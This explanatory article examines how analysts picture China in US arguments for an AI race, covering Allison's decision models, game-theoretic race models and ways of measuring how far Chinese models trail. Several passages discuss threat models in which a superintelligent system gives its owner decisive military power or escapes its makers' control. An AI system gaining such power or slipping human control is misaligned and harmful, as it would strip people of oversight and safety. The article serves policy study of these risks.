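# How analysts model China in arguments about an AI race

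## The race argument and two pictures of China

A race argument is an argument that one country must build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, or must not slow down, because a rival would otherwise build it first. In the United States, the rival is nearly always China. The simplest version is that advanced AI will bring enormous economic and military power, China is trying to build it, and so American companies must build it first.

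People apply the race argument to many different decisions. Ryan Hass, who directs the China Center at the Brookings Institution, noted in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that the Trump administration often invokes the race to explain its push for more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds military spending and limits on chip sales to the list. The argument also comes up when someone proposes that laboratories pause for safety work or that governments negotiate a treaty.

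People who agree that there is an AI race draw opposite conclusions about chip policy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants tighter chip controls to hold Chinese developers back. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, because he thought a ban would push China to make its own. Both men want the United States to win, but they disagree about how people in China would respond. A race argument therefore can't support any policy without a picture of China.

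### What a winner would gain

The prize in most race arguments is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best human minds. There is no agreed test for either. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said on the same Brookings podcast that there will be no announcement when AGI arrives and that one could argue a form of it already exists. Transformer points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A Chinese official who uses it may mean software that is useful in many industries.

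The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time. Training them takes a lot of compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. Analysts often count compute in equivalents of a particular Nvidia chip, such as the H100.

The strongest argument that arriving first matters so much relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect one. They think AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend on how good those systems are, so the leader would improve faster than the follower and even a small gap would keep growing. The leader would also use these systems for weapons research, cyberattack and missile defence, until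 it could easily disarm its opponents, nuclear forces included, and shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. The argument assumes that the winner can control what it has built, which many researchers who otherwise share these expectations doubt.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, is sceptical. In his 2025 annual letter, which Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang traces the term to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that Chinese laboratories are not years behind and would probably follow an American breakthrough closely. Unless the advantage took effect at once, he argues, the United States could not keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. This objection is good if the gap stays roughly constant, but weaker if automated research widens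 it, and analysts can't determine which will happen from knowledge of China.

Wang would rather talk about winning "the AI future", which for him includes diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy rather than its first invention. A race to spread AI through factories and hospitals has no obvious finish line, and the runner-up can still do well.

### One actor or many

The black-box model of China treats the country as one actor with one assumed goal and a fixed reaction, without looking at what happens inside it. A clear example is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI, and he wants Americans to plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He argues mostly by analogy with the United States, where he thinks soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar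 computing clusters will rouse the government, and he expects them to rouse the Chinese government too.

Aschenbrenner says outright that he does not know the Party's intentions, and he allows that Chinese officials might prove incompetent or might stifle AI with regulation because they fear it. He also examines what China could build, comparing Chinese chips with Nvidia's on cost and performance and noting that over a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. But he does not examine who in Beijing would order a crash programme, who would object, or which of their other plans would suffer.

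There is a reasonable case for assuming that China is racing. Its intentions are hard to observe and can change quickly, and if losing the race would be a catastrophe, it is prudent to prepare for a rival that is trying as hard as it can. But Aschenbrenner himself warns that in a tight race neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat. If Americans wrongly assume that China is racing, they take on some of that danger needlessly.

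Analysts who use a differentiated model of China study the aims, resources and limits of several actors separately, including the party leadership, ministries, local governments, companies, investors and the armed forces. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, takes this approach when he describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He says on the Brookings podcast that Chinese policymakers take AI very seriously and want it in manufacturing, education, health care and drug discovery. Some founders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI, but for the most part he does not see it as their overriding goal.

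Analysts can easily return to the black-box picture by saying only that "China wants diffusion", which still describes a single actor with one goal and changes only the goal. Chan's account is differentiated because he separates founders from policymakers and asks what each group wants.

A closer look at China can also be worrying. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published a research paper on China's open-weight models, *Two Loops* (2026). Developers publish the trained parameters of these models, so anyone can download and run them. *Two Loops* warns about China without describing a race to AGI. It argues that cheap open models let Chinese firms put AI into factories, logistics and robots, and that the data from all this use may build up into an advantage American companies cannot easily copy, even if their models score better on benchmarks.

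Chan and Aschenbrenner may also disagree less than it seems. Chan describes what Chinese policymakers wanted in mid-2026. Aschenbrenner, writing in 2024, predicted what the Party would want once AI became impressive enough. He thought the Party had not yet woken up, so evidence of calm today does not refute him. A differentiated account would have to show why the Party's view won't change as he predicted, or what would slow that change.

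### Where the distinction comes from

The two pictures are an example of an old problem in the study of foreign policy. In 1968 the political scientist Graham Allison published *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a paper on the crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy responded to the arrival of Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. The paper grew into his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Allison observed that most analysts explain events as the purposeful acts of nations. He objected that nations treated as single actors are "black boxes covering various gears and levers", and set out three models of how governments come to act.

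An analyst using the rational actor model treats a nation as a single person with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would bring. The analyst works backwards from what the nation did and infers that it must have had a goal which that action served best. Such an analyst would say that the United States weighed six options in the Cuban missile crisis, from doing nothing to invading Cuba, and chose a blockade because it showed resolve while leaving the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a way to back down.

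The organizational process model treats a government as a loose alliance of large organizations, each following its own routines, rather than as a single person. Leaders can choose only among the things those organizations are ready to do, and the best guess about what a government will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Kennedy at first liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike on the missiles. Air Force planners, who had classed the missiles as mobile, drew up a huge bombardment instead and told him a small strike could not be sure of success. Civilian experts worked out that moving the missiles would take six days, but only after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

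Allison's remaining model, which he called bureaucratic politics and later writers often call governmental politics, explains decisions as the outcome of bargaining among top officials. These officials have different worries and different amounts of power, and the outcome may be something none of them intended. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought at first that the missiles barely changed the strategic balance. The military chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Fidel Castro. Kennedy had publicly staked his authority on the claim that there were no such missiles in Cuba.

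Allison's chess comparison fits the outside observer of Beijing rather well. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is following one plan. After several games, the observer may start to suspect that several organizations are each moving their own pieces by habit, or that a group of players is bargaining over every move. Similarly, a new Chinese subsidy for AI chips could be a step in a plan to reach AGI first, an industrial ministry repeating last year's program with a bigger budget, or a concession to win some official's support.

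Allison wanted to keep the rational actor model, which he thought was a productive shorthand. It should work best in a crisis that a small group handles under threat to the whole nation. That supports the black-box view of China, since a sudden AGI emergency might be such a crisis. The politics model requires a lot of evidence. Allison wanted interviews with many participants while their memories were fresh, and he admitted that such access was uncommon even in Washington. Foreign analysts get far less of it in Beijing. Allison still thought the approach was worth applying to a closed party state, and he suggested that bargaining inside the Soviet leadership might explain why Moscow never built the large early missile force that Americans had feared.

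Bernstein criticized the models in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition that Allison revised with Philip Zelikow. He acknowledged the book's influence but found that it did not explain the crisis or fix some of the original's conceptual problems. It seems safest to use Allison's models as a source of questions to ask about a government, rather than as a formula for predicting what it will do.

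### How the single rival took hold

On July 20, 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan to make the country the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. American technology and defence circles noticed at once, and Transformer dates the fear of losing an AI race to that year.

More detailed readings appeared from the start. The translators' commentary, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), described a boom among private companies alongside the new official interest. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) presented the state as partly catching up with its own companies. They stressed that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into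 motion".

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the most official version of the single-rival picture in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The commissioners wrote in the *Final Report Executive Summary* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to pass the United States as AI leader within ten years if trends did not change. Axios used a much blunter headline, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called China an AI peer in many areas and asked for $40 billion in federal research money as a "modest down payment".

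The commissioners assumed that China had a plan, the means to carry it out and a will to lead. They did not assume that it was racing toward one decisive invention, and Schmidt and Work's letter never mentions AGI. Jodi Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade.

That changed over the next three years. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or computing services to a foreign country. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and according to Transformer the ideas of imminent AGI and decisive strategic advantage then spread through Washington policy circles. These ideas implied that the contest had an end point and that one country could win it.

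Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024. As Lawfare summarised it, he expected AGI as soon as 2027 and thought the race to superintelligence would decide which country dominates the world. His chapter on China also sets out how China would compete, by outbuilding the Americans in power and data centres and stealing their algorithms. He dismisses an early treaty because either side could secretly break out of it and win. He wants a lead of perhaps two years, big enough that American laboratories could spend six months of it on safety. Once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal, and China's leaders, knowing they had lost, would take it.

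This argument makes the demanding assumption that the leaders inside the black box are too driven to keep a treaty while the race is close, yet sober enough to accept defeat once it no longer is. Aschenbrenner partly recognizes this difficulty, since he also warns that whichever side is falling behind will be tempted to attack the other side's computing clusters before it is too late.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay of October 2024, makes a similar proposal in a gentler tone. Amodei calls it an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use "powerful AI" (Amodei's term, since he finds "AGI" imprecise) to gain military superiority, and would share the technology's benefits with every country that backed the coalition. Its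 worst adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

So Amodei, too, assumes a rival that weighs gains and losses and gives way when the losses are greater. He writes here of adversaries and autocracies in general, and does not ask which people in Beijing would have to accept such a bargain or what they would lose at home by accepting it. The physicist Max Tegmark described the idea as gaining ground among national security, AI safety and technology people in the United States and allied countries.

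Under President Trump, the goal of the race changed again. Several of his officials doubted that AGI was near, and Sacks, quoted in Transformer, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan nonetheless opens by declaring a race for global dominance.

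## Splitting a race argument into claims about China

Vice President JD Vance has warned that if Americans pause AI development to work on safety, they could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the remark alongside race arguments from both parties in Congress. At least five separate claims must be true for his warning to be a good reason not to pause.

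| Claim | Where a black-box argument gets it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: China wants the same AI that American laboratories want | Assumption | Budgets, orders to ministries, company plans, military purchases |
| Gap: its developers are close to the frontier | Measurement, or a guess from headlines | Chinese and American models on the same tests, with dates |
| Inputs: it has the chips, electricity, money and engineers to continue | Measurement of national totals, plus an assumption that one project could use them all | Counts of working chips, and who controls them |
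| Reaction: it would keep going if the United States stopped | Assumption | Past responses to American moves, and who in Beijing could order a halt |
| Prize: arriving first is decisive | Assumption about the technology | How much automated research speeds up progress, how fast rivals copy, whether nuclear forces would survive |

If Chinese officials mainly want AI in factories, the United States might lose market share by pausing, but not its freedom. If Chinese laboratories are three years behind, American laboratories could spend a year on safety and still lead.

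An analyst who uses the black-box model can measure the gap and the inputs carefully, but the step from "China could" to "China will" depends on assumptions about China's aim and reaction.

An analyst who gives each of the five claims an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent should put the chance that all five are true at only 33 percent. The claims aren't fully independent, since a government that badly wanted AGI would also buy the chips for it, so the figure should probably be higher. A one-in-three chance of permanent subjection would still justify a lot of effort, but the confident tone of most race arguments suggests a much higher chance.

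Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the argument differently, into four claims that race advocates need to be true: that AI could, in principle, give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could get there soon enough to justify the expense, and that trying is its best option even after rivals react. Mateusz observes that people usually argue about the last claim and leave the others in the background, although any of them could be false even if the black-box picture of China is right.

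### One game, two Chinas

The claim about China's reaction can mean that China would race whatever the United States does, or that it would race only because it expects the United States to. An observer would see the same data centres being built in either case.

Suppose the United States and China each either race or show restraint. The American payoffs stay fixed, and higher numbers are better. The United States prefers mutual restraint (4) to racing alone (3), because racing alone risks an accident. Mutual racing ranks third (2), and restraint while China races ranks last (0).

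| United States | China | American payoff | Chinese payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Chinese payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| restrains | restrains | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| restrains | races | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| races | restrains | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| races | races | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If China has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, it does better by racing, whatever Americans do. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if they hold back, and 2 instead of 0 if they race. Americans who know this should race too. Both countries then end up with 2, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

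The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who each go after a rabbit if they doubt the others. Only two of China's payoffs have been swapped, but China now prefers restraint as long as the United States restrains itself. Mutual restraint becomes a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too.

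Americans don't know whether China will race, so let p be the probability that it does. Restraint is worth 4(1 − p) + 0p, or 4 − 4p. Racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Racing is better when p is above 1/3.

China's payoffs enter that calculation only indirectly, by helping to determine p. In the prisoner's dilemma, p is 1. In the stag hunt, p depends on what Chinese leaders expect from Washington. With these numbers, they too would race if they put the chance of an American race above 1/3. A loud American commitment to racing could therefore be enough to raise p to the point where racing is the better choice for the US, though whether Beijing would react that way is an empirical question.

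The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, which are assumed rather than measured in both examples here. If holding back while China races scores −6 instead of 0, Americans should race once p passes 1/9. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses payoffs that favor restraint. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and a side that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 8/9 likely to race.

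### Where the payoffs come from

Some modellers build a prisoner's dilemma into the payoffs they choose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security score equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The score leaves out accidents that hurt both countries, so slowing down for safety can only lower a country's score.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, adds back the risk of an accident. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A lone builder either succeeds and wins or loses control and brings doom on everyone. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Building alone is worth less than mutual restraint once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. At that threshold the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag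 hunt. The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good.

How bad it would be to lose to China does not affect that switching point, but it does affect how sure Americans need to be of Chinese restraint before holding back. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, then with a 20 percent chance of doom, Americans should still race if they think China is more than about 56 percent likely to race. With a 30 percent chance of doom, the threshold rises to 74 percent. So the more likely someone thinks doom is, the more evidence they need that China will race before arguing that America should.

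In another game, called deadlock, both players prefer racing together to holding back together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses deadlock payoffs in each round. Over a whole race, two careful players earn 59 points each and two careless players earn 68 each, minus any losses from accumulated risk. Careless play leaves both worse off only if that risk rises above about 13 percent. Officials who think of AI as an ordinary industrial technology may well believe they are in a deadlock and have nothing to negotiate about.

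*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), compares the advantage of moving first with the perceived downsides of hurrying. In the model, cooperation becomes more stable when those downsides are larger, though countries may still race. The two countries are identical and hold the same beliefs about the risks, so the model cannot represent a China that is more or less worried than the United States.

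Katzke and Futerman explain why they give mutual restraint such a high payoff. They accept race advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that a rival that sees such a system coming would then have reason to attack before the system is ready. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and progress fast enough to produce such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Whoever commanded the system at home would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts.

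This argument is a good reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it doesn't answer someone who wants a modest technological lead. It also depends on the Chinese state being rational and well informed, so it too is a black-box argument, in which China's fixed reaction is restraint. A Chinese leadership that dismissed the danger of losing control would not see the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman assign to it.

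A lead can make restraint harder to agree on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who each either pause or race, where a win by racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the paper's case of bitter enemies who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, suppose that catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If the two sides are level, the paper's formulas make a pause by both stable, provided that each trusts the other. If the frontrunner's lead is big enough to win 88 percent of the time at equal effort, it would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard would race to overtake it. American hawks fear this outcome, and the model produces it from the size of the gap, without assuming that China is more reckless.

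### What the racers know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and many later models extend it. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

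A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The ceiling on skill, µ, sets how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so it rarely changes who wins when µ is large.

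Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk when the team would have won anyway, which with n teams is one case in n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

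If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

When everyone knows everything, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety level more than Δ below s. Its expected payoff would then be less than s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. At maximum enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.25 chooses a safety level of 0.25 and accepts a 75 percent risk of disaster.

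For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know both. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. Knowing no capabilities is never more dangerous than the other two cases, but the order of those two can change. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the figures are zero, 56 and 42 percent, so publishing both teams' capabilities makes that race safer than private knowledge does.

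The risk also depends on the number of teams. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero for two teams that know nothing and 60 percent for five. If several Chinese laboratories are also competing with one another, an analyst who counts China as one team may get a very different result than one who counts each laboratory separately.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck by adding a parameter, m, for how reliably a small lead turns into victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50. They found that races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because cutting corners then increases a state's chance of winning by more.

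Two states that learn their capabilities are far apart feel less pressure to race, while two that learn they are close cut their precautions. If luck plays a large part, the first effect outweighs the second. In one plotted case, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m, which is lower when luck matters more, is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6. Whether better intelligence about Chinese laboratories makes a race safer therefore depends partly on how predictable AI research is, as well as on how hostile the two governments are.

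The modellers know they have simplified the players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical racers, the United States and China, but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may be racing too. Roussel and colleagues note that parties and agencies inside each country play strategic games of their own, which may conflict with any national interest. Formal models are good for checking which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but the assumptions about China have to be justified by evidence from outside the model.

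### Is arriving first decisive?

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability must happen very fast, or rivals will notice and either keep pace or interfere. It must also overcome nuclear deterrence, because the advantage isn't decisive if the other country can still destroy American cities.

People who expect a fast leap in AI expect it to come from automated AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI engineering's dependence on coding agents may already be an early stage of this automation. They cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, even if the follower stayed only six months behind.

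Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last. They argue that AI knowledge leaks through papers, departing staff, theft and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). OpenAI said little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked when it released it in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. They admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge. Even if AI can improve itself, they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up.

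The example of o1 is strong evidence about products on sale, but weaker evidence about a laboratory that keeps its best systems for its own research. Competitors would have less to copy from such a laboratory and might not learn that a method works.

The political scientist James Fearon contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, which makes them hard to disable by cyberattack. Mateusz points out that the United States did not achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq despite overwhelming superiority.

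These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would let anyone dictate terms to a nuclear power. They are less convincing for a system far beyond human ability, because past wars provide little evidence about what it could do. But a race can be dangerous even if winning it would bring no decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

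### The case for assuming the worst

An analyst might accept that the black-box model is crude and still use it for planning, because states do hide dangerous programs. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in closed cities that most maps left out. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. If Beijing had a secret AGI project, public speeches and budgets would be poor evidence against it.

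Aims can also change much faster than capabilities. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4 percent of American economic output. Even if China is calm about AGI today, it could mobilise just as abruptly, starting with whatever chips, power stations and engineers it had by then. On this view, planners should focus on China's capabilities and give little weight to its stated aims.

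A race argument also depends on how bad it would be to misjudge China. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the government holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally disastrous. A government that cares most about survival will go ahead because 10 percent is less than 20, even if it doesn't believe that China is probably racing.

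### What a worst-case assumption costs

In the same example, if the true chance of China building superintelligence is instead 5 percent, a government that goes ahead doubles the risk of disaster. The break-even point is 10 percent, and nobody can estimate China's chance to within a few percentage points.

Worst-case thinking about China also conflicts with worst-case thinking about AI, because fear of Beijing is a reason to hurry and fear of losing control of the technology is a reason to slow down. Either course can be defended as prudent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose openly between them when he said, as quoted by Arbel and Tokson, that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The black-box model obscures this choice because it includes only caution about China.

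The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of overestimating a rival. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. In 1961, Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. They also recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In both cases, people took a large risk because they believed a rival's program was much stronger than it was. This does not prove that their caution was foolish, since nobody at the time could rule out the danger.

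A worst-case plan can also make its own assumption come true. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* states, "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression." Rendall and colleagues do not think China is visibly racing toward superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the American race story takes hold. In the stag hunt above, American actions would then be raising p. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a harsher possibility, in which a country attacks before its rival gains a decisive advantage because it fears how the rival would use it. The leading country then needs to show, believably and at some sacrifice to itself, that it would not abuse its power, but a public plan for dominance signals that it would.

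Planners can prepare for a hostile China without racing against it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. A government could also hold back while staying able to speed up if it saw China begin a crash program. That works only if the warning comes early enough, which depends on how far behind China is and how visible its project would be. Katzke and Futerman think huge data centres would reveal such a project, but concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make it much harder to spot.

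## Measuring how far Chinese models trail

The further behind Chinese developers are, the more warning Americans would get of a Chinese crash program, and the longer they could pause without losing their lead. Analysts usually measure this gap in months. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model, and estimates of how far it trailed the best American models ranged from zero to eleven months. The estimates differed mostly because people measured different things.

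Nearly all of these estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that developers and outside testers give to many models.

### What "months behind" can mean

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the capability the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the capability the leader has now. An analyst can measure the first from past results but has to forecast the second. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that people who quote a gap typically mean the backward-looking one.

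Suppose the leader's score rises by 20 points a year, the follower's rises by 15, and the follower is 10 points behind today. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower needs eight months to reach the leader's current score, so the forward-looking gap is eight months. The two figures agree only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. If the leader's score has just jumped, the forward-looking gap can be much longer than the backward-looking one.

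The forward-looking gap matters more for an American pause, because it is roughly the time Chinese developers would need to catch up with American laboratories that had paused. That estimate still assumes they could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

Analysts also have to choose how to find the matching date. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as the Chinese one. One method is to take the American models that score just above and just below it and count the days since each came out. Another is to fit a line through each country's best models over time and measure the distance between the lines. The fitted lines smooth out lucky releases, but they also hide real changes of pace. The nearest-model figure varies a lot because it falls when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows every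 day until the next one.

Analysts can usually test only the models that companies release. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch on April 7. Counting from February would add six weeks to the gap. scaling01 counts from April because outsiders don't know when other companies had their models ready.

A Chinese model can match the frontier at one skill and trail badly at another, so any single figure for the gap is an average over the skills the tester picked.

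### Turning scores into ability

Percentage points are a poor measure of a gap in ability. If two models score 97 and 99 percent on a mathematics test, the test may be too easy to tell them apart. On a test that is far too hard, both might score close to zero.

Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, handles this by estimating how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task is

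P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit above, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and one unit below, 27 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce a large table of test results. Because it estimates difficulty too, it can put models that took different tests on one scale.

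The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a variant for its Epoch Capabilities Index. As scaling01 explains, the index gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, because some tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

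No single set of tests works for long, since models eventually solve nearly everything in it. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* therefore compares models from each period on that period's tests, with the period's best result set to 100. On this measure, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model scored 94.1 in December 2024, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5.

### Eight months or two

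In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

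CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated two as uncontaminated, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on the tasks. These are PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. Six of the nine results, in percent of tasks solved, show where the difference comes from.

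| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software, public) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, public) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
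| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Combined ability score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, is 460 points above V4, so its odds on any given task are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time, and if V4 solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 58 percent of the time. But if V4 already succeeds 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than five percentage points. The same difference in ability can therefore produce a large gap in scores on one leaderboard and a small gap on another.

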